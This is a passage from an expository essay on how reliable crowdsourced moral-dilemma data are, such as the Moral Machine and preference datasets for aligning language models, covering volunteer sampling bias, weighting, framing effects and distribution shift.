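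Some recent data collections use parts of this approach. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a framework for comparing language models that recruits people by demographic group and weights the results to match census data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose collection included a second round of recruitment aimed at groups that the first had missed. The dataset's balanced subsets contain 2,215 people in five countries, including 350 in the United States. A group making up 5% of the population would have about 17 or 18 members among those 350, so its split on a question could be estimated only to within about 32 points.

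Weighting can restore a group's share of the total, but it can't replace missing people. If a group makes up 5% of the population but only 10 of 1,000 respondents, each of those 10 has to count about five times as much, which also magnifies anything peculiar to them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared weighting with training only on judgments from a panel chosen by lottery to meet demographic quotas, as citizens' assemblies are. Both methods did better than uncorrected data, and the panel ranked first under all six ways of combining the results.

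Minority samples matter even more when a system aims to help whichever group is worst off. In an experiment reported in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), the majority preferred positive film reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. Training for the worse-off group didn't bring the minority close to parity until the minority made up about 20% of the population, because the program learned each group's preferences only from that group's answers. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) derives a similar result, an error bound that depends mostly on the smallest groups' sample sizes, and recommends collecting more data from those groups.

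Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the need for minority data by fitting a low-rank model, like those described earlier, to groups instead of individuals. This improved win rates by up to 20%, but the model has the same weakness as the earlier ones when a group cares about something nobody else does. Methods of this kind also rely on stable groups, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* points out that these may not exist.

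### Should moral decisions be proportional?

Majority rule overrides the fewest people on each dilemma, and it treats like cases alike. Taking turns makes sense when the voters live with the results, as when a university department hires staff over several years. It is harder to defend for allocating kidneys, because a patient who loses a transplant when it is the minority's turn is not helped when the majority wins the next case.

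On the other hand, a minority that loses every dispute has little reason to accept the system. Proportionality also hedges against the majority being wrong. Chandak and colleagues mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that somebody unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its probability. Proportionality doesn't always require taking turns. The 37% correction above produces one fixed policy that gives the minority its share across different dilemmas while treating identical patients identically. That seems preferable for kidneys, although it requires knowing the groups and doesn't address strategic answers.

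Neither approach works well when one side believes a right is at stake. Suppose 70% of people would count a patient's past drinking against them, and 30% think this violates the patient's right to equal treatment. Giving the objectors 30% of the decisions would still leave what they see as a violation in the other 70%. A proportional rule can also protect minority opinions that harm minority groups. If 10% of people want to rank patients by sex, the rule would give them a tenth of the disputed decisions, at the expense of patients who may have had no vote.

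One answer is to exclude some choices from the vote. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age, sex or other personal features in unavoidable accidents, which would exclude many of the Moral Machine's questions. But somebody has to set these limits, and people disagree about rights too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what they exclude, who decided it, and whether the exclusion affects some populations more than others. It also says that for high-stakes uses, both the limits and the aggregation rule may need public or institutional justification.

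Comparisons alone can't identify the dilemmas that need such limits, because they don't record whether a respondent thinks a right is at stake. A survey would need a separate question about that.

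## Do millions of volunteers represent the population?

The bounds in the previous sections assume that researchers draw respondents at random from the population. The Moral Machine's respondents instead came across a website and decided to play, and people who do that may judge dilemmas differently from people who don't.

### Who answered the Moral Machine

The website opened on June 23, 2016, to accompany a scientific paper on driverless cars, and crashed half an hour later as news coverage brought in visitors. Awad and Dsouza write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that later waves of visitors came from the front page of Reddit, YouTubers who filmed themselves playing, Japanese Twitter and the Russian social network VK. They had modelled the site on personality quizzes so that people would share it, and each session ended with a summary of the visitor's choices to send to friends.

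The 2018 paper had 2.3 million respondents, according to its supplement. (Noothigattu and colleagues used a smaller version of the data, with 1.3 million people.) Four months after the launch, the team added an optional survey about age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 people filled it in, roughly a fifth of the 2.3 million. Awad and colleagues report that about 70% were male and 28% female. Most were in their 20s and 30s and had been to college.

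Visitors came from 233 countries and territories, but only 130 of them had at least 100 respondents, and their samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. The site was only in English for the first few months. Awad and Dsouza note that a map of the visitors looks like a picture of the world's lights at night, so the least connected places are mostly missing.

### What the researchers checked

Awad and colleagues first tested whether respondents' characteristics affected their answers. None of the six characteristics in the survey changed any of the nine measured preferences by as much as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, for example, but both sexes spared them more often than male ones. Even if men and women differed by 10 percentage points on a question, raising the share of women from 28% to 50% would move the overall result by only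 2.2 points.

They then reweighted the American respondents to match the American Community Survey, a census survey with 15 million records. They sorted people into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and weighted each cell by its share of the American population. They dropped the 20 cells that had no respondents, which left out less than 4% of the population. Reweighting made little difference, except to the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest preferences kept their order.

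This is good evidence that the surplus of young, educated men did not produce the main American results. But the exercise works only if the people in each cell who played are similar to those who didn't, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They also point out that the exercise would have to be repeated for the other 129 countries, and that there is no neutral way to combine the results. Equal weights give Luxembourg as much influence as India, weights by population favour the largest countries, and no weights at all favour the countries where the site was popular.

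Another check compared the Moral Machine answers with the World Values Survey. The more a country differs culturally from the United States in that survey, the more its Moral Machine answers differ from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Awad and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, and the patterns do suggest that the answers reflect real differences between countries. But they would also appear if volunteers everywhere shared the same bias. If the site's visitors in every country favoured the young by 10 points more than their compatriots do, each country's figure would be 10 points too high, though the differences between countries would still be correct.

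### Why more volunteers don't help

Suppose a population is evenly split on a dilemma, but 55% of the sort of people who volunteer choose the first option. A survey of volunteers then has two sources of error: a bias of 5 points, and chance. The typical error (formally, the root mean square error) combines them:

typical error = √(bias² + chance error²).

A random sample of *n* people has no bias, and its chance error on an even split is 0.5/√*n*. This equals 0.05, or 5 points, when *n* = 100. A random sample of 100 people is therefore as accurate as an unlimited number of volunteers with a 5-point bias.

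| Respondents | Typical error of a random sample | Typical error of volunteers with a 5-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.02 points |
| 1.3 million | 0.04 points | 5.00 points |

The usual margin of error adds false confidence because it covers only chance, not bias from who volunteers. With 1.3 million volunteers, a researcher would report 55%, plus or minus 0.1 percentage points, when the true figure is 50%. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more certain of a wrong answer.

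A small difference in participation rates can produce such a bias. If 1.3 million of the world's roughly 5 billion adults take part, that is 260 in every million. A 5-point bias arises if 286 in every million people on one side of the question take part and 234 in every million on the other. Someone who looked only at the data could not detect this difference.

### Meng's identity

Meng expresses the error of any survey in terms of the correlation between answering and opinion. Let *R* be 1 for everyone who answered and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be 1 for everyone who favours the first option and 0 for the rest. Among the people who answered, the share in favour is the population average of *R*·*G* divided by *f*, the fraction of the population that answered. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of *G*, leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. A covariance is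 a correlation ρ multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). So

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of *G*, or 0.5 for an even split. This is an exact identity and requires no assumption about how people came to answer.

With 1.3 million respondents out of 5 billion, *f* is 0.00026 and the middle term is 62. An error of 5 points then requires a correlation of only 0.05/(62 × 0.5), or about 0.0016. Most research would treat a correlation that small as zero. But in a random sample from 5 billion people, the correlation is typically about 0.000014, 114 times smaller.

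If the Moral Machine had attracted twice as many visitors of the same kind, the bias would still be 5 points, and ρ would have risen to 0.0023. A larger sample helps only when it includes nearly everyone. Meng calculates that if ρ were 0.05, data on half of the American electorate, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

The true correlation for the Moral Machine is unknown. Researchers can't estimate it from the answers alone, because the data include only people who took part. They would also need to know what everyone else thinks. The correlation can also differ from question to question, so a sample might be nearly unbiased on sparing pets and badly biased on jaywalkers.

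Elections are one of the few cases where a survey can be checked against a count of everyone's choices. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as sex and race, but the survey still underestimated Donald Trump's vote in every state. Among people who later voted, the correlation between answering the survey and supporting Trump averaged −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Before further weighting, the 4,035 respondents in California were no more informative about Trump's share of the vote there than a random sample of 13 voters.

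That survey reached between 0.02% and 0.06% of each state's voters, similar to the Moral Machine's share of the world's adults. A correlation of 0.003 would bias the Moral Machine's result on an evenly split question by about 9 points. This illustrates how much bias could result from selection like that in an election poll, but it isn't an estimate of the Moral Machine's actual bias, because a game about driverless cars attracts people for different reasons than a poll does.

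Smaller surveys can be more accurate in practice too. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of vaccination in India with official records. Both overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose, but the survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was further off than the one with 2,700.

Meng's identity attributes all error to who answered. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that this leaves out other survey errors, such as misreporting, and that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The objection is fair, because a survey whose bias stays constant can measure changes well. Similarly, the Moral Machine data can be used to compare countries if the bias is about the same in each. It may not be, since someone who plays an online game about driverless cars is probably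 more unusual in a poor country than in a rich one.

### What weighting can repair

Awad and colleagues reweighted their data by *poststratification*, which means they estimated opinion within each group and then averaged those estimates according to the groups' shares of the population. Suppose 1,000 volunteers say whether a car should spare a pedestrian or a passenger, and each of four groups makes up a quarter of the population.

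| Group | Share of population | Volunteers | Would spare the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 25% | 560 | 80% |
| Younger women | 25% | 240 | 70% |
| Older men | 25% | 180 | 60% |
| Older women | 25% | 20 | 30% |

Of all the volunteers, 73% would spare the pedestrian. The poststratified estimate is (80 + 70 + 60 + 30)/4 = 60%. A quarter of its weight comes from 20 older women, each of whom counts 28 times as much as a younger man. Partly for this reason, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 300 randomly chosen respondents, even if no bias remains.

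*Multilevel regression with poststratification* makes better use of small cells. It fits a model that predicts opinion from characteristics such as age and sex, and pulls each cell's estimate towards that prediction, as the hierarchical models described earlier do for individuals. It then averages the cells as before.

In the example, younger women are 10 points below younger men. If the same difference held among older people, 50% of older women would spare the pedestrian. Of the 20 answers from older women, 30% spare the pedestrian, with a standard error of about 10 points. If groups typically depart from the model's pattern by 10 points as well, the two figures should get about equal weight, and the estimate for older women becomes 40%. This raises the estimate for the population from 60% to 62.5%. (A full model would adjust the other cells slightly too.) The method can also estimate empty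 cells, such as the 20 that Awad and colleagues had to drop, but those estimates depend entirely on the model.

Neither method corrects for differences that the researcher didn't measure. For example, if half of every group is keen on technology, and 70% of keen people but only 50% of the others would spare the pedestrian, the true figure is 60% in every group. But if 90% of the volunteers in each group are keen on technology, the survey result is 68% in every group, and weighting by age and sex doesn't change that.

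To remove this bias, a researcher would have to ask respondents about their interest in technology and know how common it is in the population. The Moral Machine survey did ask about religion and politics, which may be more closely related to moral views than income is. But Awad and colleagues could not weight by either, because the census data they used cover only age, sex, income and education.

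In Chooi's study, weights that the pollsters calculated after the election brought the error for Trump down to about the level for his opponent, Kamala Harris, because they used the election result. Chooi also tried a correction that could have been made before the election. It assumed that the correlation between people's opinions and whether they answered the poll was the same as in 2016, and it reduced the typical error in Trump's state results from 13 points to 5. Researchers who study moral dilemmas have no equivalent of the 2016 result from which to estimate that correlation.

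### Samples that researchers recruit

Even the largest cross-cultural study of sacrificial dilemmas relied on volunteers. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reported the answers of 70,000 people who had used another section of the Moral Machine website. Each judged three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save five people from a runaway trolley. Of the about 20,000 who described themselves in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32, and 73% had a college education. On average they leaned left and were not very religious.

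Averaged over countries, 81% of volunteers would divert the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person. If that person's body stops the trolley, 72% would divert it, and 51% would push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier study with random samples of 1,000 people also found the difference between the first two versions in the United States, China and Russia, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the order. The percentages themselves are less certain. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the high figure for the footbridge may partly reflect who took part, and say that, as far as they know, no research group has tried to collect moral preferences from nationally representative samples in 42 countries.

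Researchers who collect opinions about language models have more often recruited their respondents. The 2024 PRISM dataset recorded how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated models' replies and included samples matched to the British and American censuses.

AI developers have since run their own studies. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they disagreed. According to OwnYourAI, a consultancy that summarized the project, the participants came from 19 countries, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. With an average of about 53 people per country, a typical country's split on a question would be uncertain by about 19 percentage points under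 the Hoeffding bound, even if the samples were random. The survey could show broad agreement or disagreement with a rule, but not what the public in any one country thinks.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, collects people's reasons as well as their rankings. It pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for a good reply, and scores based on these criteria predicted held-out human rankings. Knowing people's reasons may help a system generalize to new prompts, but it doesn't make those people more representative of the population.

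*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper on the Community Alignment dataset, describes a much larger study of 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. The paper, written partly by researchers at Meta, reports that people's preferences varied substantially more than the replies of current language models. Samples of about 3,000 people per country keep chance error small and let researchers compare groups within a country.

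Preference data can also come from an existing survey. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of preferences for training language models from the Integrated Values Survey, which uses nationally representative samples and draws on decades of careful sampling. But the survey asked people about their values, not which of two replies they preferred, so converting their answers into preferences between replies requires assumptions that the respondents never checked.

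A recruited sample isn't necessarily random. "Representative" often means that the sample matches the population on a few characteristics. The election survey's sample did, but its respondents came from a panel of people who had signed up to answer polls. Paying people to answer surveys on many topics should still make taking part depend less on their opinions about driverless cars, and any advantage a recruited sample has over the Moral Machine comes from this.

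Volunteers' answers can still add some information to a small random sample. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. If a volunteer survey typically has a bias of about 5 points, the most accurate weighted average of the two gives a random sample of 1,000 people ten times the weight of 1.3 million volunteers, so each randomly chosen person counts as much as 13,000 volunteers. Asking a random sample some of the same questions would also give a direct estimate of the bias.

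### What the Moral Machine was for

The Moral Machine's creators never proposed to program cars with its results. Awad and Dsouza say they wanted to start a conversation about what people expect of driverless cars. The 2018 paper warns policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society prefers. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree with critics that experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs. They think experts should know what the public thinks so they can prepare for objections, explain unpopular decisions and perhaps break ties among themselves. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article by members of the team in Behavioral Scientist, says local governments would need to survey representative samples of their own citizens.

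This answers the charge that the project put policy to a popular vote. It is less convincing as a defence of the sample, because describing public opinion requires a representative sample just as much as acting on it does. Awad and colleagues suggest that their respondents resemble the internet-connected people who are most likely to adopt driverless cars early, but those cars will also endanger pedestrians who have no interest in buying one. Describing opinion and deciding policy were also closely linked in practice, since Awad, Dsouza and their colleague Iyad Rahwan worked with Noothigattu and others on the voting system built from the same data.

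The bias matters less for the proposed uses when the answers are more lopsided. Visitors choosing between young and elderly characters spared the young about 74.5% of the time. If the population were evenly split on a typical dilemma of this kind, people who would spare the young must have been almost three times as likely to visit the site as people who would spare the elderly. Selection that strong is possible but would be surprising. By contrast, visitors preferred staying on course to swerving by only 53% to 47%. If the population were evenly split on that question, people who prefer staying on course would have to be just 13% more likely to visit. A commission that wanted to break a tie on it would therefore need a different sample.

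## How much do the answers depend on the dilemmas and their framing?

Even a random sample of people can answer only the questions researchers ask. Moral Machine visitors had to choose which group would die, and they couldn't say that a difference between the groups shouldn't matter. A different question might have produced different answers, and asking more people the same question doesn't correct for this.

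### When people can choose equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the Moral Machine's preferences for women, the young and people of high status came from forcing people to choose. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's mix of age, sex and ethnicity. They asked about eight features one at a time instead of showing mixed groups of characters. For example, they asked whether driverless cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. A random half of the respondents could also answer that cars should treat men's and women's lives equally.

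When people had only two answers to choose from, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% chose to save women. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. So nearly all of the people who save women when forced to choose don't want a car to favor either sex. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

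"Treat equally" may have appealed to people because it doesn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed the third answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered age, sex and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes.

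Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want self-driving cars to act on it.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues accepted that their visitors couldn't state a preference for equality, but argued that the new option is itself a framing. One could describe the same policy just as accurately, but much less attractively, as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions after the second study reworded them. That study also used a different sample, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. They added that every Moral Machine dilemma varied at least two features, so visitors who thought age irrelevant could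 have ignored it. If millions had done so, the data would have shown no preference for the young.

The reply also includes unpublished data from the Moral Machine website. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could use nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The answers of the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider mostly matched the dilemma results. The most common position was not the midpoint for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and legal over illegal crossers. The midpoint was most common for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences. The sliders and dilemmas clearly conflicted only on social status, where people favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

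This is useful evidence, but each slider started at the website's estimate of the visitor's preference, which may have influenced where people left it. About two-thirds of these visitors never touched the least-used slider. Results from both methods favor cars ignoring social status, but they differ on age. The methods also measure different things, because a person can think a car shouldn't consider age and still prefer that the child survive when somebody has to die.

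A designer could first ask people which features a policy may consider, then how much each should count. Freedman and colleagues did something similar when they asked 100 people what a kidney policy ought to take into account. This could also reduce the number of judgments needed. If a policy may not distinguish between people by age, sex, fitness or status, the Moral Machine's 20 character counts shrink to two, one for humans and one for pets, which reduces its features from 22 to four. Qiu's formula with *c* = 1 then gives a requirement of about 12,000 answers instead of 80,000.

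### Time pressure and "no preference"

In a survey of 406 people in November 2021, researchers tested other changes to the format. Each respondent judged eight dilemmas in which a car could continue and hit pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers. The dilemmas varied only the number of people and the colour of the traffic light, and respondents could answer that they had no preference. Half the respondents had at most 15 seconds per dilemma.

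People chose swerving in 62.5% of cases, continuing in 18.6% and "no preference" in 18.9%. A survey with only two options would have recorded the "no preference" answers as favouring one side or the other. As in the Moral Machine, people tended to save the larger group and those who obeyed the law. Time pressure made them more likely to choose swerving. The viewpoint of the pictures (passenger, pedestrian or observer) made no clear difference.

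The researchers also asked people how likely they were to use a driverless car after reading different descriptions of the cars. Willingness fell after descriptions that emphasized crashes and rose after descriptions that compared those crashes with the record of human drivers. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, so each one's effect is hard to separate from that of its position. This part of the survey measured willingness to use the cars, so it doesn't show that beliefs about a car's abilities change people's moral choices.

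### Wording and order

The best-known wording effect comes from a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants were told that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and they had to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of people chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when it was worded as "400 people will die".

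Training in moral philosophy doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. In similar problems, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky option when the text described deaths and 32% when it described lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the others.

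The order of the dilemmas also affected the answers. Participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average was 3.2 (slightly good) when this case came first, but 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came after a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Ratings of pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

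Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to respond, but the wording and order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems.

Some apparent framing effects may be reasonable responses to ambiguous language. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", it makes sense for them to prefer the certain option only in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the wording had less effect when a problem came second, even though the words were the same.

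The type of question can change the answers too. In six studies with 719 participants, *Moral preference reversals* compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who rated the acts separately judged the direct killing to be worse, while people who saw both together judged it to be better. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people about pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. Participants gave effectiveness more priority in matching tasks, where people typically fill in a number that makes two options equally good, than when they chose between the treatments or rated them. Most methods in earlier sections use comparisons, so they capture the views people express when they see two options side by side.

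### How large are these effects?

Reviews of this research mostly find moderate effects. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) collected experiments on wording and order and calculated the difference between the two groups' answers in each. If 88% of people agree with a judgment in one version and 66% in the other, the difference is 22 points, so Demaree-Cotton concludes that 78% would have answered the same way in both. This figure averaged about 80% across the experiments that found an effect.

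McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that comparing two separate groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. When 88% give an answer under one framing and 66% give it under the other, the share who would change could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people under different framings to avoid this problem. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

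The relevant figure for predicting a group's split is the difference between groups shown different wordings. McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same outcomes. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. For a two-option question, that corresponds to about 60% choosing an option under one wording and 40% under the other. Journals seem to have published small studies mainly when they found large effects. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.22 standard deviations, or about 54% against 46%.

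About 85% of the measured effects came from the disease problem or variations on it, so the average may not apply to dilemmas about cars or kidneys. The effects were about the same size for students and non-students, and in online and in-person studies.

An online review, *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, concludes that order effects are probably real but mainly affect borderline cases, and that an earlier dilemma tends to make later judgments stricter. It finds little support for the claim that disgusting smells or clean hands change moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton likewise expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions than for the unusual dilemmas in experiments, though that still needs testing.

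As with sampling bias, a shift of a few points changes the majority's choice only where opinion is closely divided. A different wording could reverse the narrow preference for staying on course among Moral Machine respondents. It probably wouldn't reverse their much stronger preference for saving the young, but adding a third option could.

### Why more respondents don't help

Suppose researchers could describe a dilemma in many equally accurate ways, and each wording shifts the share of people who choose the first option up or down. Let σ_f be the standard deviation of these shifts. The researchers pick *F* wordings at random and divide *m* randomly drawn respondents equally among them, with one answer each. If the aim is to estimate the average share over all possible wordings, the expected squared error is about

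σ_f²/*F* + σ²/*m*,

where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, or 0.5 for an even split. Each wording's shift affects everyone who reads it, so extra respondents reduce only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more wordings.

For example, let σ_f be 5 percentage points, as it would be if half of the wordings produced 55% and the other half 45%. That is close to the average effect after McDonald and colleagues' correction. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of the formula:

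| Respondents | 1 wording | 5 wordings | 25 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 738 | 5.3 points | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 5.02 points | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 1.3 million | 5.00 points | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |

With one wording, increasing the number of respondents from 738 to 1.3 million reduces the error by only 0.3 points. Keeping the 738 respondents but using 25 wordings reduces it by 3.2 points.

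Some studies already vary the wording. In O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), *Wording effects in moral judgments*, participants judged 15 stories using one of four adjectives: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". If those four were a random sample of the reasonable adjectives, using all four instead of one would halve the error that comes from the choice of adjective.

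If every dilemma in a survey is worded in the same way, the wording can also affect the rule a program learns. *Moral judgment reloaded*, which presents a standard set of dilemmas, reports that the word "kill" pushes people towards doing nothing and "save" pushes them towards acting. If every dilemma asked whether the car should swerve and kill someone, a program would learn too large a penalty for swerving and apply it to every new case. The dilemmas in that set use both words in the description and neither in the final question.

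The order of the dilemmas is easier to deal with. Few Moral Machine visitors saw the same sequence, so order effects should largely average out across the whole group. They can still distort a voter model based on one person's 13 answers.

The formula covers only differences between the wordings that researchers might use. If every wording forces a choice between two deaths, averaging over more wordings won't remove the effect of forcing that choice. Averaging also makes sense only when the wordings are equivalent. "Kill one" and "save five" can describe the same act, so averaging the responses to them can be reasonable. A survey that lets people reject a feature altogether poses a different question from a forced choice, and averaging the two sets of results wouldn't answer either question.

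### Dilemmas in the survey and dilemmas in use

The bounds in earlier sections assume that the dilemmas a system will face resemble those in the survey. An error rate of 2% means the policy is wrong on 2% of dilemmas drawn the same way as the sample.

Suppose that no kind of dilemma is more than *w* times as common in use as in the survey. The error rate in use adds up the frequencies of all the dilemmas that the policy gets wrong. Each of those frequencies is at most *w* times its frequency in the survey, so

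error in use ≤ *w* × error in the survey.

With *w* = 20, an error rate of 2% in the survey can become 40% in use. For example, the policy might get every dilemma involving a cyclist wrong, and such dilemmas might make up 2% of the survey but 40% of the decisions that cars face. If the errors fall on dilemmas that are less common in use than in the survey, the error rate goes down instead.

To guarantee an error of at most 2% in use, the error in the survey must therefore be at most 0.1%. For 1,000 possible rules and a teacher who makes no mistakes, the PAC formula with δ = 0.05 then gives 9,904 labels, compared with 496 for a survey error of 2%.

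If designers know how common each kind of dilemma is in actual use, they can choose survey questions in the same proportions. They can also reweight existing answers by kind of dilemma, much as poststratification reweights answers by group of people. When *w* is 20, every 1,000 reweighted answers are worth at least 50 answers about dilemmas drawn from actual use.

Neither method helps with dilemmas that never appear in the survey, because no finite *w* covers them. In the Moral Machine, each choice leads to certain death for one group. The team acknowledges in Behavioral Scientist that the scenarios are simplified and leave out uncertainty about outcomes. A real car would have to compare, for instance, a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian with a 50% chance of breaking a passenger's leg. The 22 features can't represent such a choice.

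A designer could fill the gap by minimizing expected deaths, but then the car would cause any number of broken legs to avoid a tiny risk of one death. The Moral Machine answers neither support nor contradict that rule. Earlier research suggests that people may not reason this way about risk. When outcomes were uncertain, participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this had the best expected outcome.

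The features also omit legal duties, such as who had the right of way at a junction, what a manufacturer owes its passengers, or whether the law forbids treating people differently by sex. The only legal detail they record is whether pedestrians cross legally. Some details that do appear are ambiguous. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT’s moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self‑driving cars*, report that relatives who tried the website disagreed about whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient, and so reached different judgments. A program trained on their answers would treat this as a moral disagreement about doctors.

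The gap is narrower for kidney exchanges, because they have records of the patients they have to compare. But Freedman and colleagues' survey used only two ages, so it doesn't show how much the age difference between a 48-year-old and a 55-year-old patient should count.

### Dilemmas as a test of machine ethics

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that dilemmas can't measure how ethical a machine is, even when the survey's dilemmas perfectly match the situations the machine will face. A *benchmark* is a data set together with a measure of performance, such as the share of images that a program labels correctly. If the data are people's answers to dilemmas, the measure shows how closely a program agrees with those people on average. Anyone who calls the program "ethical" because it scores well is substituting survey answers for moral facts.

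LaCroix argues that this also misunderstands the purpose of dilemmas. Philosophers compare similar cases to find out which difference changes our intuitions, and then try to explain why. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 as part of a discussion of abortion, and it was useful partly because few people have prior opinions about trolleys. Philosophers can then conclude that if you have certain intuitions, a particular principle may explain them. Dilemmas are designed to have no clear answer, so there is no correct answer for a machine to give.

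LaCroix accepts that agreement with people is the best available measure if there are no moral facts, but objects that researchers often present agreement as more than that. Companies also have an incentive to advertise a car as ethical if it passes an accepted test. LaCroix does not object to dilemmas when the data represent what researchers want to measure and the researchers are clear about what that is.

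LaCroix argues convincingly that agreeing with respondents doesn't show that a system acts ethically, but much of the research in earlier sections is unaffected. One of LaCroix's examples is Kim and colleagues' use of Moral Machine data to test their hierarchical model. That test measured how well the model predicts people's answers, so those answers are the right standard for it. Also, not every Moral Machine question is a true dilemma, since few people find it hard to choose between a child and a cat.

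The objection is also statistical. Philosophers choose cases that are hard, and people's answers to hard cases vary the most with wording, with question order and from day to day. A test of such cases would be a poor guide to how a system handles ordinary decisions, and its answer key would depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### Does the project make safe cars less acceptable?

Furey and Hill think the Moral Machine does practical harm. Members of its team had argued earlier that driverless cars create a social dilemma, because people approve of cars that minimize deaths but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. Furey and Hill respond that most people don't believe in simply minimizing deaths, and that the project hides this by leaving out the cases that show it.

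They give three such cases. They say most people think it is wrong to push the man in the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Most also think a parent may refuse to divert a trolley from five strangers towards the parent's own four children. If a car must hit one of two vehicles, it seems unfair to choose the one whose passenger is wearing a seatbelt, even though that passenger is more likely to survive. If morality allows people to favour their families, a car that protects its passengers need not be immoral.

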